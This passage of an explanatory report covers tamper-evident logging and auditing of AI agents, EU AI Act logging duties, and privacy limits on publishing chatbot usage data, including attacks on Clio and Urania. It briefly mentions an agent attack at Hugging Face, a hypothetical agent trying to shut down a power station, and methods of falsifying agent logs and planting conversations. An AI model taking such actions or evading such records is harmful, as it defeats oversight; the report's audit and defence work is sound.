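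The shop therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to someone it does not control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that even an append-only log, where software can add entries but not change old ones, requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. The manager can still rewrite anything recorded since the last fingerprint was sent, so it helps to send them often.

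The toy function is too weak for real use because the manager could bring the final fingerprint back to 533 by also changing the third refund to 146 euros. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Checking one entry in a long chain can mean recalculating thousands of fingerprints. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, represents the whole log. In a log of eight entries, an auditor who has the root needs only three other fingerprints to check an entry, those of the neighbouring entry, the neighbouring pair and the other half of the log. With a million entries, the auditor needs about 20 and does not have to see the text of the other entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events.

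This mathematics is not new. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps. It also describes how Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, brought Merkle trees into use across the internet.

### Correct fingerprints on false records

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect the integrity of a log, meaning that nobody can change its entries unnoticed. They do not show that the log is complete or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the furniture shop's agent had never logged the 84-euro refund, the chain would still be consistent.

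An AI agent's log can pass an integrity check and still be false. The log usually comes from the agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the harness of aider, a programming agent, leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The harness also kept a hash chain over the log, and the chain passed verification on all 28 false records.

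Logs can lose events without such interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the log in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of 365 unaltered logs (9%) from five harnesses would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so that rate is not typical of agent software.

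Careful reading is a poor defence. The researchers altered one place in each of 115 logs, and three people read each copy.

| Reader | Altered logs judged altered | Clean logs judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |

Gemini caught the most alterations mainly because it flagged material as altered too readily. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong AI model could not identify them even with the original for comparison, so readers would probably detect cruder alterations more often.

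An independent record worked much better. The sandbox in which the agents ran kept its own copy of the messages between harness and model, and software compared it with the harness's log to find anything the harness had omitted or invented. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarms on 84 logs that the researchers had not altered. Those 84 include the SWE-agent logs with missing replies, so the rules must have allowed for that gap. Zero false alarms in 84 logs is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

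Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None of them keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the same software writes it, and the other thirteen don't keep even that. An AI model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant code for each. A model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16 and gave the last one partial credit. People reviewed some of the study's other judgements but not these. Even so, a deployer should assume that its framework's log can't be independently checked unless it has arranged for that.

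### Testing a company's claim about its agent

Companies make broad claims about their agents that their logs may not confirm. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email". The claim does not specify what period it covers, what counts as approval, or which records would show whether it is true.

Zhao rewrites the claim so that an auditor can test it. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must be covered by a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's fingerprint, and a person must have approved it before the email went out. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep their own log.

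| What the three logs contain | Zhao's verdict on the email |
|---|---|
| All three agree, and a person approved the grant in time | Followed the rule |
| The user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | Broke the rule |
| The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| The gateway delivered an email that the agent's signed log omits, from an account that people also use | Undecidable |

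The click does not count, because the agent's own software recorded it. A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, also treats such confirmations as insufficient by themselves. The furniture shop would therefore have better evidence of its supervisor's "yes" if the payment system had recorded it with the order number and the amount. Neither record would show whether she understood what she was approving. Asking for a click on every action may make people approve without thinking, so Zhao prefers approval of clearly limited batches.

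A single email that broke the rule disproves the claim about March, but proving the claim requires evidence that no email is missing. Zhao's proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict, and a verdict that the claim is true would be wrong in the second history. Signing the log does not help, so the auditor needs a record from another source, such as the mail gateway, that would have shown the extra email.

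The proof depends on what counts as another source. Zhao treats the firm's mail and identity teams as independent of the team that runs the agent, which is reasonable for an internal audit. In a lawsuit against the firm, however, all three logs would belong to the defendant. Zhao also assumes that an agent's log may omit actions but never invents them, and the fabrications that Dai and colleagues produced show that this assumption can easily fail. The email case uses made-up records, and Zhao has not tested the method on real ones.

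### One task spread over several companies

Suppose the shop's agent asks a courier's agent whether the lamp broke in transit, and the courier's agent asks a warehouse's agent for a photograph. Each company has its own log, with its own clock and numbering. The shop's log records the question and the answer, but not where the answer came from.

A shared trace identifier helps an investigator match log entries across all three companies. The shop's software creates this number at the start of the task and passes it on with every request. OpenTelemetry's traces use such identifiers, and its field names for generative AI make it easier to compare entries written by different software. But if the courier's software drops the number, the investigator can't use it to match the courier's entries to the others. The number also doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone who has seen it can copy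 it.

Agent identities deal with that weakness. The IETF draft builds on OAuth, a system in which an authorisation server issues permissions as digital tokens that the recipient can verify. The courier could check that the shop's agent had permission to ask for the delivery record. The draft also requires audit records to be tamper-evident. However, Zhao points out that the draft's minimum list of fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so an agent's log could satisfy the list by recording that it sent an email without recording to whom.

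*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a more detailed link. When one agent delegates work to another, the receiving agent's log stores the requester's identity, the limits of its authority and the fingerprint of the matching entry in the requester's log. If the shop later altered its version of the request, the courier's fingerprint would no longer match.

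Bindschaedler and colleagues also publish the fingerprint of each batch of entries on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a test network. In the tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history without a false alarm, as expected from the mathematics. The researchers state that completeness is not one of their goals.

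They recommend the blockchain for companies that have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. Within one company, they consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Publishing fingerprints also does not oblige anyone to hand over the log. The courier could publish a fingerprint every hour for years and then lose or withhold the entries, and an investigator could prove only that the records once existed.

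The proposed log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid customers from recording it. The log would therefore be more useful for establishing which agent took an action than why. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack drew much of their evidence about motive from the agents' written reasoning.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, or as safety components of products covered by its Annex I. The furniture shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the text as amended in July 2026. The law calls the developer of a system its provider.

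| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use and keep the logs it controls |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use |
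| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which gives the full text, sets a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The developer of a recruitment system has no such list and must work out which events are relevant.

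*Article 72* comes closest to requiring that someone study the records. It obliges the provider to actively and systematically analyse data from deployers or other sources to check that the system still complies. The effort must be proportionate to the risk, so a small developer of a simple system may need to do much less than a supplier of hospital software.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If an agent tried to shut down a power station and a safety system stopped it, the definition would not cover the event, although the log could help prevent another attempt.

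Article 21 lets a competent national authority demand the logs under a provider's control if the authority gives reasons, and requires it to treat them as confidential. The article gives no equivalent right to customers, researchers or journalists. Since July 2026 the EU's AI Office can also demand information from developers of general-purpose models and carry out evaluations. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

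*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law, lists the new dates for the high-risk obligations, which include event recording.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready.

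Logging is one of the subjects still without a finished standard. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), and Zhao found it still at that stage in September. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval on 29 September. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* describes the European standard as requirements and guidance for AI logging in any sector.

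A log of what the software does may not show why a failure happened. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient evidence when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures begin with unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter accepted 200 recommendations in an afternoon, but not whether she read any of them. The objection is sound, but recording enough detail to address it would also mean monitoring the recruiter closely.

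### The case for wider duties

The Act's logging duties probably would not cover most of the Hugging Face attack, the best-documented agent incident. The attack came mainly from tests of a research model, and the Act excludes systems developed solely for scientific research and most testing before release. Outsiders could study the transcripts only because OpenAI invited them.

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect and connect monitoring data. They suggest combining monitoring of models' written reasoning with long-term data on how AI spreads through a sector and what incidents follow. No single company's logs could contain all of this information.

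Recording more events would not cost much. At 512 bytes each, the additional records for 100 million events would take up about 51 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reading the records costs far more, and a log that nobody reads can do harm if a company presents it as proof of oversight. Even an alert that somebody reads may not lead to action, as happened at OpenAI two weeks before the attack.

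Well-organised records are easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared text searches with searches of labelled fields in synthetic logs. In searches for delegated tasks, about one in 13 text results was relevant, and in searches for decisions by safety rules, about one in 77 was. Every result from the labelled fields was relevant.

The security risk is harder to remove. An agent's log may contain passwords, customers' details and descriptions of weaknesses an intruder could exploit. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore encrypt each entry separately, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. Zhao recommends that independent records contain only the fields needed to settle a claim, with limits on who can see them and for how long.

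Requiring independent records of consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, would therefore be more useful than requiring logs of everything. Payment systems and mail gateways often keep such records already, and software can compare these short lists with the agent's own every night. If the furniture shop compared its agent's log with its bank statement, it would find an 84-euro refund that the agent had failed to record. Harmful advice in a chat doesn't appear on a bank statement, so the nearest equivalent to an independent record is the user's own copy of the conversation.

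## Privacy limits on publishing usage data

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries, made by roughly 650,000 people over three months, for researchers to study. AOL had replaced each person's name with a number, but all of one person's searches carried the same number. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a nearby subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Two New York Times reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches, including one about numb fingers, were hers. AOL apologised and took the file down, but other people had already copied it.

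Linking supposedly anonymous data to a particular person is called re-identification. AOL removed the names from its search data but left in details that could identify people. A chatbot conversation usually contains more of these details than a search query, because people describe their situation in full sentences. This is a large part of why AI companies publish totals and keep the conversations private.

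### Three tests for anonymous data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to anonymous data, but it still covers personal data that a company wrongly calls anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on how to decide whether data is anonymous. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contains three tests, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald puts into plain words in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. The right-hand column applies them to AOL's file.

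| Test | Data passes if | How AOL's file failed |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details in it belongs to only one person | Probably only one user had searched for Lilburn landscapers and for several Arnolds |
| No linkage | Nobody can match it to other data about the same person | A reader could look up people called Arnold in Lilburn |
| No inference | Nobody can use it to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | Mrs Arnold had asked about numb fingers |

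A conclusion about a person counts as meaningful only if it depends on that person's data. Suppose a study finds that most programmers use Claude to fix bugs. A reader may guess that a programmer she knows does the same, but she would make the same guess if he had never used Claude. To check this, the EDPB suggests producing the published data with and without the person's record and seeing whether the conclusion follows from both versions.

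Data that fails a test for anonymity may still be anonymous, but the company then has to examine whether someone could single out a person in practice. Protecting nearly everyone is not enough, because the EDPB treats a whole dataset as personal unless re-identification is unlikely for each person in it. By that standard, being able to identify Mrs Arnold, one of 650,000 users in AOL's search logs, would be enough to make the whole dataset personal.

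Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. A table of totals may be anonymous to the public while the company that keeps the underlying conversations can still trace the totals back to them. The company can also limit its own staff's access. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees get no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research.

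According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, so the wording of the guidelines may change. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper, and that warning will probably still apply after any revision. A file that is safe to publish today may therefore not be safe in five years, and nobody can recall the copies.

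### How a hidden number can be recovered

Most publishers of usage data leave out small groups, as Anthropic does with Clio. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) left out groups of fewer than 50 conversations in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, their study of Google's image model. Requiring a minimum number of conversations protects privacy less than also requiring a minimum number of accounts, because one person with 60 conversations could make up a whole group.

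Simple subtraction can defeat a minimum. Suppose a study sorts 100 conversations by how frustrated the user was. It reports 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium", and hides "high" because too few conversations fall under it. The hidden number is

100 − 70 − 29 = 1.

Anthropic, which gives this example, counts the recovered number as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about a person or organisation. That is reasonable here, since a reader learns that one of 100 unknown people was very frustrated but not which one. It would be a poor rule if the 100 people were the staff of one recognisable firm and the hidden category was "planning to resign". The publisher could also hide "medium", so that readers learn only that 30 conversations were medium or high, but researchers would then lose a useful figure.

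A reader can also expose someone by combining two tables that each look harmless. In an example from the EDPB, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report lists six engineers, five of them in a team costing €480,000. The sixth engineer therefore earns €70,000. Anthropic argues that combining its own studies in this way is not effective because each one draws a new random sample from a different period. The argument holds as long as Anthropic keeps sampling this way, and the company says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample.

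A large group does not protect its members' privacy when they all answer the same way. If a manager learns that her whole team answered a survey and nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5, she knows that each of them rated it 3 or lower.

### Two assessments of Clio

Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to re-identify people in the data from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves.

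| | Imperial College London | Annamalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Real group descriptions and totals from the pilot | Public WildChat conversations mixed with invented ones |
| Possible victims | Any Claude user in the sample | 100 invented patients |
| What the attacker could do | Study the published data and public sources | Also plant conversations before Clio ran |
| Outcome | Re-identified nobody; linked one group to an open-source project | Recovered the illness of about 2% of targets among 100,000 chats, with Claude models |

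Imperial's team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. Anthropic told the team which attacks the data should withstand, including linking a named person to a conversation, working out a private fact about someone, exposing a small group such as one religious congregation, and revealing a company's secret plans. An attack could succeed without narrowing the candidates to one person. Anthropic considers narrowing them to 20 people much more serious if the subject is ending a relationship than if it is swimming.

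The team linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated phrases specific to that software. This exposed nobody, since many unrelated people use the project. Anthropic still plans to substantially raise its minimum number of users, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and test future releases itself with the team's method. It is encouraging that the team exposed nobody in two weeks, though a determined attacker could spend longer.

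*CLIOPATRA* describes an attacker who knows a target's age, sex and some symptoms and wants to learn their illness. The attacker plants conversations that are likely to be grouped with the target's and to influence the description Clio writes for that group. The planted conversations also count toward the group's size, so a group with only one real member can meet the minimum.

With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack recovered the illness of 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. It guesses only when it finds a clear answer. The run with 1,000 chats is the better evidence of how reliable those guesses are, because all 26 were right. The attack also made no wrong guesses among 100,000 chats, but 2% of 100 targets is about two people, which is too few to establish reliability.

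Two of Clio's defences did badly. Its first step is supposed to remove identifying details, but when Claude 3 Haiku summarised the invented patients' conversations, the sex remained in 53% of the summaries and the illness in 49%. Across four families of models, the final privacy check rejected none of the 163 group descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted an illness. It gave more than half of them the best possible mark, often on the grounds that age and sex are common details and that the descriptions contained no names, though an attacker who already knows the target's name doesn't need to find it there.

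Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, because the effort would be far out of proportion to the reward. Anthropic publishes the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. These conversations would also have to survive random sampling from a very large volume, fall into one group, and get past automated checks and human reviewers.

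Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot itself weakens this defence, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance and have something to gain from publication. They also cite Anthropic's own reporting on misuse as evidence that malicious users already send Claude huge numbers of conversations. They argue that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

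Random sampling is Anthropic's best argument, because an attacker who plants conversations still can't put the target's own conversation into the sample. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, and the attack worked 2% of the time when the target's conversation was included, an attacker seeking one particular conversation would succeed once in 50,000 attempts. His chances would be better if the target discussed the illness with Claude every day, or if he was willing to expose any one of thousands of people. Sampling therefore protects a particular person much better than it protects users as a whole.

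Both assessments involve some conflict of interest. Anthropic arranged the audit, and Kairouz also co-wrote Urania, Google's rival to Clio. They also address different questions. Imperial's result is good evidence that the pilot data exposed nobody, while *CLIOPATRA* gives good reason not to treat Clio's layers of protection as a guarantee. Higher minimums would make planting harder but not impossible.

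### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a company publishes. The company meets the limit by adding random noise to its results. Let *x* be a set of conversations and *x*′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. *M* is the process that turns conversations into a published result, and *E* is any possible outcome, such as "the published count is above 100". The process is differentially private if, for every such pair and every outcome,

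Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

Here Pr means probability and *e* is about 2.72. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At *ε* = 1, no outcome may be more than 2.72 times as likely with a person's conversation as without it. The number *δ* (delta) allows for rare exceptions and is normally tiny. The formula compares data with and without one person's record, as the EDPB recommends, but also limits the difference.

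To protect a count, Urania adds a whole number drawn at random from a distribution called the discrete Laplace. The probability of adding *k* is

(1 − *a*) / (1 + *a*) × *a*^|*k*|, where *a* = *e*^−*ε*.

At *ε* = 1, *a* is 0.368. The count stays unchanged 46.2% of the time, and each further step from the true count is 0.368 times as likely as the one before. The figures in the table hold if each user has only one conversation.

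| Noise | Probability | Published count for 120 users | Published count for 5 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.2% | 120 | 5 |
| 1 up or down | 34.0% | 119 or 121 | 4 or 6 |
| 2 up or down | 12.5% | 118 or 122 | 3 or 7 |
| 3 up or down | 4.6% | 117 or 123 | 2 or 8 |
| More than 3 | 2.7% | Below 117 or above 123 | Below 2 or above 8 |

An error of 3 is 2.5% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one. A researcher would hardly notice the noise in the larger group's count but could do little with the smaller group's.

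If one of the five users had never taken part, the true count would be 4, and the probability of publishing a 5 would be 17.0% instead of 46.2%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2.72, exactly the limit. Someone who sees a published 5 has some evidence that the fifth person was there, but cannot be sure.

Noise also corrects the weakness of a fixed minimum group size. If the minimum is 50, an attacker who knows 49 members of a group can infer from the group's publication that the target is the fiftieth. With noise at *ε* = 1, a group of 50 is published 73% of the time and a group of 49 is published 27% of the time, so the attacker can no longer be certain.

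Each new release weakens the protection, because the values of *ε* add together. If a company published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, each time at *ε* = 1, a reader could average the results and get very close to the true count. The combined *ε* would be 100, which is too high to protect anyone in practice. Companies therefore set a limit on the total *ε* in advance, called a privacy budget.

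### Urania and what it costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chats. It groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when choosing the center of each group, so that no single conversation can shift the centers much. It then adds noise to the count of conversations in each group and drops groups whose count falls below a minimum.

For the groups that remain, a model reads a sample of the conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest counts. A model that sees only these keywords writes the group's description, so it cannot reveal a name from the conversations even if it makes mistakes or is manipulated. Liu and colleagues prove that the total *ε* is the sum of the amounts used for the central points, the group sizes and the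 keywords. Writing the description does not increase *ε*, because processing results that already satisfy the privacy guarantee cannot weaken it.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026, with a total privacy budget *ε* of at most 0.04. Since *e*^0.04 is about 1.04, adding one conversation could make a published result only about 4% more likely. A single count with that budget would typically need noise of up to 75 in either direction. The study's roughly 800 groups averaged about 2,600 conversations, so an error of 75 would be about 3% of an average group but more than 60% of a group of 120. The actual noise may have been smaller, because random sampling leaves most people out, which provides some of the protection.

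The privacy guarantee reduces the accuracy of more than the counts. Annamalai and colleagues describe a substantial loss of usefulness even at weak privacy settings, including a drop in the number of topics Urania covers. The final keyword lists that Liu and colleagues build from private conversations have only about 200 entries, so a topic that fits none of them may get only a vague description. An empty group that passes the minimum by chance receives random keywords, so Urania can occasionally describe a subject that nobody discussed. Tucker-Ray and colleagues do report that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those from a system without the guarantee. However, a general summary that reads well can still omit the unusual conversations that a safety researcher most wants to find.

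Researchers also often can't see how attributes combine. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with such privacy guarantees, notes that earlier work mostly releases noisy totals for one attribute at a time. A reader might learn that 10% of conversations concern law and that 8% of users are frustrated, but not how many people with legal questions are frustrated.

In return, Urania resists attacks that use planted conversations better than Clio does. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version built on Claude models, 48% of their guesses were correct at *ε* = 25 and 65% at *ε* = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Both settings give extremely weak privacy guarantees, since *e*^25 is about 72 billion, and the researchers chose them to allow the comparison. Google's budget of 0.04 is far stricter.

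Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, though, and a person may have many. For someone with 20 conversations in Google's sample, the effective *ε* would be up to 0.8, which means that including those conversations could make a result up to about 2.2 times as likely. That is still good protection, but at *ε* = 1 per conversation, the same person would have almost none. A company that advertises differential privacy should say whether its *ε* covers a conversation or a person.

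### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

Differential privacy protects only what a company publishes. The conversations stay on its servers, and a court can order it to hand them over.

Many publishers and authors, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI over the use of their work to train ChatGPT. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but under the order it had to keep many chats that users believed were gone. The duty to save new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already preserved.

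The publishers wanted to examine 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers agreed (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search for the publishers' works and hand over only the conversations that involved them. Wang rejected this proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Lee's figures for the total number of logs are inconsistent. He writes that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions, but also that the 20 million were 0.5% of them, which would make the total four billion.

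OpenAI objected that each log was a complete conversation. According to the French report *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* (2026), OpenAI compared this to hearing a whole private discussion instead of a five-second snippet. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found them adequately protected by the reduction to 20 million logs, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the use of the evidence.

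The full sample is much better evidence because the publishers can use it to calculate the share of conversations that contained a copied article. With only the matching conversations, they could have counted the copied articles but not worked out that share. Wang also considered the other conversations relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, an exception in US copyright law that depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original. A chat that answers a question about the news without copying a sentence could still replace a visit to a newspaper's website.

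Removing names protects users less than the ruling might suggest. Most long conversations are unique, so many of the logs would probably fail the EDPB's isolation test, and some would reveal who wrote them, as AOL's queries did. The court order is what mainly protects users, because it limits who can read the logs and what they may do with them. That protection is adequate for evidence in a lawsuit, but it would not justify publishing the logs.

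The parties have since fought over whether the sample is complete. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of withholding evidence and acting in "bad faith" (Ray, 2026, *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*). They also accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As a penalty, the court could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats.

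In September the publishers asked the judge to decide parts of the case in their favour without a trial (TheWrap, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*). They were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Deleting data and keeping evidence

A company that deletes conversations quickly has less data that could leak or that a court could demand. It also destroys evidence that people, including its own users, may need. For example, both sides in *Raine v. OpenAI* relied on Adam Raine's stored conversations.

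Anonymising a copy does not resolve the conflict. The EDPB points out that anonymising data without deleting the original does not limit how long a company stores personal data. If Anthropic published perfectly anonymous totals but kept every conversation, a court could still ask for the conversations.

Deletion can also make the remaining chats unrepresentative. People who use a chatbot to get around a newspaper's paywall may be more likely to delete their history than people who ask for recipes. If so, a sample of surviving chats would contain too few copied articles, however large it was.

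A court could reduce both problems by ordering a company to set aside a random sample of new conversations before users can delete them. A sample of 20 million is more than enough to measure most rates. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced an article, the sample would contain about 200 of them, and the estimated rate would be accurate to within about 14%. Keeping billions more would make the estimate only slightly more precise. A sample would not help someone who needs a particular conversation, so a separate order would have to cover the accounts involved in a dispute.

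Companies can also delete text and keep a short factual record. To account for a refund, the furniture shop needs the order number, the amount, the time and the supervisor's approval, but not the customer's explanation that she bought the lamp because her eyesight is failing. If the shop keeps a hash chain, it can erase an entry's text, keep the fingerprint and still verify later entries. But somebody could work out a short entry by calculating fingerprints for every likely amount and looking for a match. The shop should therefore mix a secret random number into each fingerprint and erase that number with the text. After that, nobody could prove what the deleted entry had contained.

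The EU AI Act limits how soon a company can delete logs of high-risk systems. Where the Act requires the company to keep them for at least six months, deleting them after 30 days would be unlawful, even if the company had promised to do so.

### Ways to share what remains

Researchers who want to study real use have four main options.

| Option | What outsiders get | Main limit on the evidence | Main privacy risk |
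|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Sizes and descriptions of groups | They cannot check labels against the text | Subtraction and planted conversations, unless noise prevents them |
| Supervised access | Answers to their own questions, or text under strict rules | The holder or a court decides who gets in | Someone with access leaks the data |
| Donated chats | Full text from volunteers | Volunteers are unusual | The text identifies donors or people they mention |
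| Public release with consent | Full text for anyone | People may behave differently if they know others will read it | Nobody can recall the copies |

Supervised access can take different forms. In Anthropic's pilot, researchers wrote the questions but never saw a conversation. In the New York Times case, a court order lets the publishers' lawyers and experts read whole conversations. They can learn far more this way, but the arrangement relies on every reader to obey the rules. Anthropic's version is safer for users, but the company calls the process slow and resource-intensive. It began working with its partners in February 2026 and published the data in August.

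Consent is a better basis for releasing text than removing names, but people often agree to less than a company would like. A user who lets OpenAI train on her chats has not agreed to let it publish them. Stein justified the order partly by noting that ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, but few users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. WildChat's users did agree to publication, but Annamalai and colleagues report that the dataset contained sensitive conversations. Those conversations are no longer in the dataset, though other researchers may still have old copies that include them.

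A user cannot consent on behalf of the other people she writes about. A woman who donates a chatbot conversation about her father's cancer also reveals his diagnosis, which is his to share. Anyone who collects donated chats should therefore remove details about other people as well as the donor. If removing those details would make the text unusable for research, the collector should instead keep it under supervised access.

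Donated chats can also make published totals more trustworthy. Suppose volunteers donate 5,000 conversations, and readers find 100 invented facts in them, of which the company's grader detected 60. The grader therefore misses about 40%. If the company runs the same grader on its private logs and publishes a noisy count of 6,000, a better estimate would be 10,000, provided that false alarms are rare. Nobody outside the company has to read a private conversation. The correction assumes that the grader misses the same share of invented facts in other people's chats as in the volunteers'. The company could test this by having its own staff read a small sample of chats from users who have agreed to it.
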